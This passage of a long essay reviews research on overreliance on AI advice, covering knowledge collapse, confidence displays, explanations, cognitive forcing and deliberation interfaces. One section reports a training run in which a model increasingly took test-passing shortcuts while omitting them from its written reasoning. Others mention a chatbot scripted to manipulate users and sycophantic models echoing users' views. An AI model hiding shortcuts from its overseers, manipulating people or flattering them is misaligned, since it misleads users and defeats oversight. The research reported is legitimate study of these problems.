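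Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated both points. If AI produces some general knowledge of its own, the stock of knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate personal advice still makes it smaller than it would otherwise be. If AI improves pooling, the stock still dwindles as the advice's accuracy grows without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. They expect AI to create new knowledge mainly where a machine can check the result, such as in games, algorithm search and formal proofs.

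AI has since produced general knowledge in mathematics on a scale that the paper doesn't consider, so the assumption that it produces none is plainly wrong for that field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

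But mathematics is also close to the best possible case for the objection. A computer can check a proof, and a theorem doesn't go out of date, so d is near zero for the results themselves, if not for people's understanding of them. By contrast, somebody has to observe how courts apply a new tenancy law, or whether a drug causes harm after ten years. AI's contributions do extend beyond proofs. Kallel and El Louadi point to its predictions of protein structures and the weather, but people can check those too, by comparing them with measurements. The model remains most worrying where knowledge changes quickly and checking is slow.

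### People who keep learning anyway

The model also assumes that everyone is alike. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every society has people who maintain knowledge for others' sake, and compares them to grandmothers, who use decades of experience to help raise children who are not their own. AI advice doesn't weaken these people's motives, because they never worked for the private benefit that it replaces. Curious people who learn for pleasure would also help maintain knowledge.

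Robbins is right that even a small group of such people would prevent the stock from reaching zero. Mathematically, they have the same effect as an AI that produces some general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues had already analysed. But a small group may not preserve much. In the simplified equation, if a tenth of the population keeps up an effort of 0.6 and everyone else stops, the stock settles at 0.06. Experts who enjoy answering questions also need people to ask them, and on Stack Overflow the questions disappeared.

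### Limiting the AI's accuracy

Since accurate advice discourages effort, Acemoglu and colleagues consider making it less accurate on purpose. In their best policy, a regulator suspends personal AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps the advice's accuracy at the level that maximises welfare. If the stock of general knowledge is high enough to begin with, the suspension is unnecessary.

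Kallel and El Louadi consider limiting the accuracy of AI impractical. No company wants to make its product worse, and a company that did so alone would lose its customers. Governments would have to agree on a definition of accuracy and check compliance across borders, and the countries that lead in AI have the least interest in a limit. Kallel and El Louadi think rules within particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, are more realistic.

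The mathematics gives further reasons for doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their average result over an unlimited future, so losses during a suspension of any finite length don't count, however large they are. The cap would also leave little room for error, because in very large communities where collapse is a real danger, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level at which collapse becomes certain. To set such a cap safely, a regulator would need a good estimate of the elasticity, which nobody has.

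The Stone Center's summary, published in July 2026, still presents the two-phase policy and doesn't address the objection about incentives. It adds only that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may work too.

Pooling knowledge better looks more promising, because nobody has to make a product worse and a single country or profession can start alone. Kallel and El Louadi favour it for these reasons, and suggest that universities, professional bodies and open repositories could check and share what people learn. Public records of how people reached their judgements might help in the same way. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also wants public institutions to do this work, and argues that markets reward private prediction far more than checking and sharing, which would mean the work needs public money.

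### One pool or several

Pooling helps in this model because every contribution contains something a person has newly discovered. An AI that learns from people's existing beliefs may instead take in its own earlier advice. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a separate model.

Each person starts with an independent estimate of the same quantity, then repeatedly averages their view with the views of people they listen to until everyone agrees. The best possible consensus is the plain average of all the original estimates, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the consensus the group reaches.

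Even without AI, there is usually a gap between a group's share of the population and its share of the influence. For example, one group might be twice as large as another, with members of both five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The larger group would contain 67% of the people, but its estimates would have about 76% of the influence, because its members keep hearing their own views repeated.

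An AI now averages everyone's current views, blends the result with its previous output and reports it back to them. If it updates quickly, it learns from views that already favour the larger group and that it has itself influenced. Its designers won't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether any weighting of the two groups would narrow the gap under varied conditions. They find that a range of weightings works if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none does if it updates too quickly. Favouring the smaller group doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because it can overcorrect when the groups mix freely and can also fail when they hardly mix.

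They then compare one global AI with several local ones. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A local aggregator, such as a specialised AI or a local newspaper, learns about a topic only from the group that knows it. Local aggregators bring people closer to the truth on both topics than they would be without an aggregator. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI gives a group the same weight on one topic as on the other. If it gives more weight to the group that knows the first topic, that group also gets more weight on the second, where it has no first-hand information.

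The model's result depends largely on that restriction. A current chatbot can presumably draw on doctors for medical questions and lawyers for legal ones, which makes it more like a collection of local aggregators than the global AI in the model. But choosing the right experts helps less if those experts now form their views by asking the chatbot.

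## Showing the AI's confidence, evidence and reasons

Doctors and lawyers who consult a chatbot still have to decide whether to believe each answer. A designer can help them decide by changing what appears on the screen, whereas capping the AI's accuracy or pooling what people learn would take a government or a whole profession. Many systems now show how confident the AI is, give reasons for its answer, or present the evidence behind it.

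Showing confidence, evidence and reasons should affect different parts of the inequality p × d × L > c, which compares the value of checking advice with the effort it takes. A statement of confidence shows users how likely a particular answer is to be wrong (p). Reasons and evidence should make checking easier (c) or more likely to expose a mistake (d). In experiments, however, displays often do none of this and change only how often people accept advice.

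### Calibrated confidence

An AI is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is calibrated, 54 of the first group and 24 of the second are right.

Someone who would get 70% of either kind right alone can use these figures to decide when to follow the AI. If they follow it when its confidence is high and use their own judgement when its confidence is low, they get 54 + 28 = 82 answers right, which is more than either they or the AI would get alone. They can do this without knowing whether any particular AI answer is right.

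Calibration doesn't guarantee this gain. An AI that gave 78% confidence for each of 100 answers and got 78 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its user couldn't tell from the confidence scores which answers to doubt. Overconfidence also removes the gain. If the AI claimed 75% confidence in the doubtful answers but was still right on only 60% of them, the person would reasonably accept all its answers and get 78 right.

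In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a program judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative and gave a confidence score with each verdict. The scores were informative, since the program was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident but only 18 of the other 25. People who saw its verdicts and confidence scores got 89% right, compared with 84% for the program alone and 82% for people alone. Everyone who had the program's help saw both, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence scores.

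### Numbers and words

Chatbots often express doubt in words, and people can react very differently to similar phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses, and small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is 28 points, and most writers would treat those phrases as interchangeable. A numerical confidence level avoids this ambiguity, although it can be just as wrong as a phrase.

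Microsoft gives designers examples of both numerical and verbal expressions of uncertainty, such as "I am 60% confident that…" and "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It warns that these can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. The experiment behind this guidance tested only verbal hedges. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. They could also follow its links or search the web themselves.

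When the AI hedged half of its answers in the first person, people agreed with it about 75% of the time, compared with 81% when it never hedged. They also got more questions right, 73% compared with 64%. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like…", had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Lower agreement can't explain the gain either, because rejecting more answers at random from an AI that is right half the time leaves accuracy unchanged. More likely, the hedges made people check. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Even so, people with no AI were right 74% of the time, so hedging only brought AI users back to about that level. This AI was wrong unusually often, though, and a more accurate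 one would have more to offer.

### Models that guess

An AI can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, tracks this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined.

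The rate differs greatly between leading models. In the company's tests of October and November 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Suppose that each knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Of the other 40, Argon would answer about two wrongly and decline the rest, so 60 of its 62 answers would be right, or 97%. Astra would answer about 24 wrongly, so 60 of its 84 answers would be right, or 71%. A user would be right to trust almost all of Argon's answers, but trusting Astra's as much would be a serious mistake.

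The rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its later GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Users who had learned to double-check the older model's facts could notice the change only by continuing to check.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. In the rankings on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

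### Why reasons persuade

A confidence score can show users that an answer needs checking, but it doesn't help them check it. The AI's reasons should help more, because a user who finds a flaw in them can reject the conclusion.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people and three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. On each task, the AI was about as accurate as people were. Some participants saw only its verdict and confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for logic questions it gave a short argument.

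Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for instance, people got 88% right with highlights and 89% with confidence scores alone. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Part of the problem is that such an explanation supports only one side. In one case, the AI wrongly judged a book review to be positive, with 62.7% confidence, and highlighted the review's most positive sentence. A reader who stopped there would miss the negative ending. When participants described how they had used the AI, 9% mentioned using its explanations to skim the text, and only 5% mentioned using them to check its reasoning. People can also write an argument for almost any answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote one for every wrong option.

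Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting words both for and against the AI's verdict when its confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews below the threshold, so becoming more sceptical of all 25 could not help much unless people could tell which seven it had got wrong.

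Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did about 5% better with an explanation than without one. Most people could easily spot these mistakes, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that such disappointing results arose because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task in most earlier experiments. Someone who has to read a passage to verify the AI's explanation of it might as well answer the question unaided, or skip the reading and accept the AI's answer.

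In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, people who saw the drawn route accepted wrong exits about as often as people who didn't, with no detectable difference. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of effort to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right…") worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong exits.

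People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the earlier experiment on AI advice, by contrast, stakes had no detectable effect on the loss of accuracy. One possible reason is that anyone can solve a maze with enough effort, but effort alone doesn't supply a missing fact.

The tenant with the deposit faces a similar choice. Calling an advice line may be more trouble than it is worth. Showing the relevant rule next to the contract clause would help more than several paragraphs of legal reasoning from the chatbot, because the tenant could compare the two in a minute.

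Mazes are close to an ideal case for explanations, however. The explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw, and a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Legal arguments are harder to check, because one can omit a decisive exception and still look complete.

### Reasons drawn as graphs

A diagram might make long written reasons easier to check. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a language model's reasons into a graph. Each box contains a shortened statement, and lines show which statements support or contradict others. In an experiment, 204 people answered 15 puzzles. After answering each one, they saw either the graph or ordinary text with the same reasoning, and could change their answer. On five of the puzzles, the AI's reasons led to a wrong answer.

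The graph helped people with verbal logic puzzles. Those who saw it were 14 percentage points less likely to follow the AI to a wrong answer than those who read the text, and 13 points more likely to replace the AI's wrong answer with the right one. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where these differences were 20 and 18 points. The graph made no reliable difference on easy puzzles.

With visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the pattern in a grid of shapes, the graph led people to reject right answers more often, by 19 points, and correct wrong ones less often, by 23 points. This is probably because the boxes described the shapes in words, so people had to match each description to the picture before they could check it. Several asked for the system to highlight features in the picture instead. This fits the maze results, where the drawn route helped but the written one did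 not.

Users were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles, where it improved their judgement, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it made their judgement worse. A company that chose between these displays by asking users which they liked would have picked the worse one for both types of puzzle.

### Opening the sources

Evidence differs from reasons because users can examine it without accepting the AI's argument. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI fact-checker using eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false and its confidence as a percentage. They could also open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

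One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Overall, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

That 37-point gap is much larger than the 12 points in the used-car experiment, but the choices were different. Asking for more research is easier than declaring the AI wrong, and participants did not have to do the research themselves. Every group also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Participants did report using this evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

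Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Having the documents on the same page probably helped, although participants also knew that their task was to judge the AI.

Explanations made people less likely to check the source documents. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. They didn't accept detectably more wrong verdicts when given explanations, and an accurate explanation can save time. But if an explanation misrepresents its sources, fewer readers will find out.

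Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that people would judge the content, but participants tried to guess which sources were reliable. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though they couldn't know where the numbers came from. The AI's stated certainty also influenced participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds were right equally often.

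### More agreement, not better judgement

A designer could also show how different kinds of evidence contributed to an answer. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues had a model assess each asking price once from the photographs, once from the car's specifications and once from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also got written explanations.

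People who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and those with all the additions were right 66.9% of the time. The second group did better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 77.4% of right verdicts instead of 67.8%, but they also overrode fewer wrong ones, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice grew only from about 12 points to 13.

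With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would be useless or harmful. The first row of the table shows the actual results. The other two rows show how accurate people would have been with a less accurate AI if they had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the first row.

| How often the AI is right | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations added |
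|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications influenced them mainly when the two agreed. For those cars, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 38% to 25%. When the verdicts differed, showing them had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. People apparently treated it as confirmation from two sources, although both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in each.

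Disagreement between the verdicts may well be a useful warning outside the experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about the AI's reliability.

Their results show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a display. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI and its explanations 75%. Because the AI was more accurate than people alone, anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their score, even an instruction to obey it. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept right advice and wrong advice. A better display should widen the gap between the two rates.

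Displays and other interventions look less effective when judged by whether they improve appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved it, five found that an intervention worsened it, and six found no clear effect.

### Written reasoning and the real cause of an answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates this reasoning just as it generates the answer, and training shapes both, so the reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. A user might mistake it for a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

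Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what it does. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

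According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots that people use. But the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine even at the start, before the penalty had much effect. Google gives this result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

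Models may also differ in how easily they can adjust this text. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The researchers who released the model couldn't have known this because the test did not exist yet.

An explanation written for the user is even less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. When Wang and colleagues prepared their puzzles, they had a model write reasons for randomly chosen wrong answers. These reasons couldn't describe how the model had reached the answers, because the researchers had picked them. But a careful reader could have caught many of the mistakes in them. Half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, and 43% used false or invented evidence.

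### What a display can promise

Users can check the reasons an AI gives as an argument for its answer, but those reasons may not describe how the model reached it. For many decisions, the argument is enough. A route through a maze proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it, and a tenancy rule applies to the deposit whether or not the chatbot used it to produce its answer. Auditing an AI for hidden bias is harder, because the auditor needs to know what actually led to its answers.

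A confidence score of 90% can mean that 90% of answers with that score have been right, but only if someone has tested this on similar questions. The developer would need to test it again with each new model. A score tested on general knowledge questions is little help to a tenant judging an answer about housing law.

Showing the relevant rule beside the contract can let a tenant check the AI's answer quickly enough for the check to be worthwhile. But a tenant who is happy with the answer may still read neither the rule nor the contract.

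## Getting people to reason before they accept advice

Designers can make it harder to accept an answer unread by requiring people to think before they see the answer or before they can accept it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty conclusions.

The mildest way to encourage people to reason before they accept advice is to delay it. For example, a tenant who asks an AI about a deposit might wait half a minute for the reply. The interface could also hide the reply until the tenant asks to see it or records their own judgement. A stricter interface would ask the tenant to write down their reasons. The most demanding would show the tenant's reasons next to the AI's, one by one, and have the tenant settle each disagreement.

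### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested making people wait for an AI's advice, showing it only on request, and having people record their own judgement before seeing it. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. The screen showed which ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing these with the picture.

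Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestions with an explanation of how much they reduced carbohydrates and how similar the flavour was. In one version, they also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations, but participants had to wait 30 seconds to see them, click a button to see them, or answer first and then decide whether to revise.

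| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People found the right ingredient about half the time by themselves, but only 8% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one with an explanation. Cognitive forcing reduced that drop by a little under half.

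Across all meals, however, forcing made no detectable difference, and the table implies why. People with explanations were right 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they must have been right about 72% of the time when it was right. The same calculation for forcing gives about 67%. Forcing therefore helped people tell right advice from wrong, since the gap between how often they accepted each grew from about 8 points to 19. But it also led them to reject more right advice, which was three times as common as wrong advice.

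If w is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing raises overall accuracy when

19w > 5(1 − w)

which holds once w exceeds about 21%. At the experiment's 25%, the gain is only about one right answer in a hundred. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same shifts would cost nearly four. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, so the threshold could be well above or below 21%. But the better the AI, the weaker the case for forcing people to think about every answer.

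The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This doesn't show that a delay works as well as a recorded judgement, because each participant used only two of the nine designs and each design had only about fifty users.

### Who dislikes forcing, and who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but the average ratings show only a mild one. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). With forcing, they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task no harder with forcing, and much preferred either kind of help to having none.

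The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may reflect the people more than the designs, since someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow its mistakes whatever the design.

The researchers also measured "need for cognition", a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by almost the same amount in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. The share who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half. The difference between these gains was larger, but it could be due to chance.

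Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs that force people to think before accepting advice mostly benefit those who already enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The figures make this a reasonable concern but do not firmly establish it. Oddly, the half of participants who most enjoyed thinking gained the most from these designs, but was also the only half that trusted them less and wanted to use them less.

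### Forcing on harder tasks

Someone who looks again at a plate of food can see the potatoes that the AI missed. In later experiments, a second look at the task revealed less, and forcing people to reason before accepting advice did worse.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

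The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that asked "what if" accepted it most often. The difference between them was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The paper nevertheless concludes that the question about assumptions reduces overreliance. Yet in its second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and the participants' traits, people who answered that question had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Until someone explains this contradiction, the experiment is poor evidence for either question.

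The control group may also have been unusually careful, because all participants rated how ready the draft was before the forcing step, and recording a judgement is itself a mild form of forcing. In separate interviews with twelve people, the questions did change what participants looked at. Some who had read only the draft went back to the plan and the source document. These were apparently the right places to look, but looking there does not guarantee finding the mistake.

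*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable benefit from requiring people to reply in writing to a warning about manipulation. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to manipulate them at ten points. For instance, it praised one hotel over a nearby one that was cheaper and better rated. People went along with 71.7% of these nudges when they had no protection, and with 53.7% when an animated dog barked and named the suspected tactic in a warning they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, they went along with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures.

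The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best, but it did not show the benefit that the simple warning did. Perhaps people concentrated on getting past the dog, or perhaps the groups were too small to reveal an effect.

Forcing methods failed most clearly in a study of psychiatric cases. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on 373 people who judged the risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. None reduced the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, also cites findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

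These results make sense if forcing mainly increases attention. In the inequality p × d × L > c, people who must wait or answer anyway have already spent some of the time and effort that checking takes, c. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly interpret forcing as a change in the time and effort that people weigh. But forcing does little for d, the chance that a check reveals the mistake. For example, someone can study a psychiatric case for a long time and still not learn whether the patient will become violent.

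Showing only part of an explanation is another way to make people reason for themselves. In de Jong and colleagues' *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each saw the AI's solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. People who saw a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong solutions than those who saw none, but more than those who saw a full one. When an explanation makes an answer easy to check, showing all of it is apparently better.

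### Advice without a verdict

All these designs delay or interrupt a recommendation, but the person still ends up judging whether the machine's answer is acceptable. Miller argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that this is their main weakness. Even when the interface withholds the answer, it gives information only about the option the machine would recommend.

Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which lists the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask which of the patient's symptoms and test results support that diagnosis and which count against it, then do the same for heart failure. The AI may draw on medical knowledge that the doctor lacks, but the doctor decides which diagnoses to consider and how to weigh them.

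Withholding the AI's recommendation keeps people from accepting it without thinking, but the AI can still influence them. For example, a system that omits one abnormal blood test can steer a doctor without recommending anything. Withholding the recommendation also deprives users of useful information when the AI is much better at the task than they are.

Some evidence suggests that the form of advice can protect people where forcing them to reason first fails. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when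 the same kind of system only flagged features of the situation.

The flags left people to work out the implications themselves. But at best, participants could only decide as they would have without the AI, so this shows that flags can limit the harm from bad advice, not that they preserve the benefit of good advice. People might have ignored them.

An AI can also present its advice as a question. If a user argues that a diet works because a friend lost weight on it, the AI would typically explain that one case proves little, but it could instead ask whether one person's result shows that the diet works for others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Danry and colleagues (2023) found people judged the logic of statements better with questions than with explanations or no feedback. A question works only if the person can answer it, which is easier when the problem is a flaw in logic than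 when it is a missing fact. Questions can also be as leading as statements.

Advice that doesn't recommend a choice may affect people unevenly, as forcing does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier research in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations without a recommendation.

### Support before the decision

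People who receive a recommendation tend to reason backwards, starting with the answer and then checking whether the facts fit it. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied an alternative with 32 professional pilots who had to decide where to divert a flight. One form of support recommended an airport. Another, called continuous support, helped pilots assess the situation throughout the flight, before they had to choose. Continuous support helped them reason forwards from the information and consider things the system didn't cover. They also decided faster when they had both forms of support.

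That last result matters because most ways of making people think take time. A pilot who has followed the weather and the state of the runways already knows most of what they need to judge a recommendation. The same approach could work for the tenant if the chatbot first helped them find the deposit clause, the inventory and the landlord's letter. But the system has to be in use while the situation develops, and people often turn to a chatbot only when they want an answer.

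### Comparing reasons point by point

When an AI offers only a verdict, a person who disagrees can only accept or reject it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma et al., 2025) presents a system in which people give their view on each relevant factor, see the AI's view on the same factors, and discuss the differences with a language model before updating their decision. In an experiment, people relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better with this system than with ordinary explanations. The system differed from these in several ways, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

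With such an interface, a loan officer might assess a café owner's request for £15,000. Before seeing any advice, the officer scores four factors from −2 (a strong reason to refuse) to +2 (a strong reason to lend) and types a short note beside each. The screen then shows the AI's scores and notes.

| | Officer's first score | AI's score | Officer's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | +2 | −1 |
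| Existing debt | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Missed payments | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −1 | +4 | +1 |

The officer and the AI agree on debt and savings, so the officer can concentrate on income and missed payments. The AI's note on income gives last year's total, but the officer's note records that £9,000 of it was an insurance payout, so the officer keeps the low score. According to the AI's note on missed payments, both fell in the week when the applicant changed banks. The officer confirms this in the statements and raises the score to 0. An ordinary system would have shown only that the officer wanted to refuse the loan and the AI recommended lending.

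The officer now leans towards lending, but by much less than the AI's total suggested, and may offer a smaller sum. The officer and the AI had each made one mistake, so accepting either original verdict whole would have meant accepting an error. The written notes also let the officer see their own reasoning. Without them, an officer who changes their mind may forget noticing the insurance payout.

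The interface has to lock the AI's scores before the AI receives the officer's. Otherwise, a sycophantic model may move its scores towards the officer's and hide the disagreements that make the comparison useful. The comparison also doesn't reveal mistakes that the officer and the AI share. If the café owner has concealed a second loan, both will score the debt at +1, and the officer will move on to the factors they disagree about.

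### Showing writers how much they borrow

People who write with AI may not notice how much of its wording and judgement they have adopted. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people did two tasks about a short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one of them. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more closely in wording and sentiment. The researchers then built an editor that shows writers, as they type, how closely their text follows the AI's.

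Four people tried the editor while thinking aloud. The researchers report that it can make writers more aware of what they reuse, but a trial this small cannot show whether it improves their writing. The suggestions in the main experiment contained no mistakes, so copying them was not overreliance in the usual sense.

A similarity score is also easy to misread. A tenant could lower it by changing a few words while keeping a mistaken legal argument, or raise it by correctly citing the same rule as the AI. The score is most useful as a prompt to ask where an opinion came from. The loan officer could learn more from past cases by checking how often they changed their own score after seeing the AI's, and how often the change turned out to be right.

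### Time, irritation and abandoned tools

A 30-second wait before each decision adds 50 minutes over a hundred decisions. If the wait alone produced the average result of the meal experiment, people would get about one more of those hundred decisions right. That may justify the wait when diagnosing cancer, but hardly when choosing a substitute for rice.

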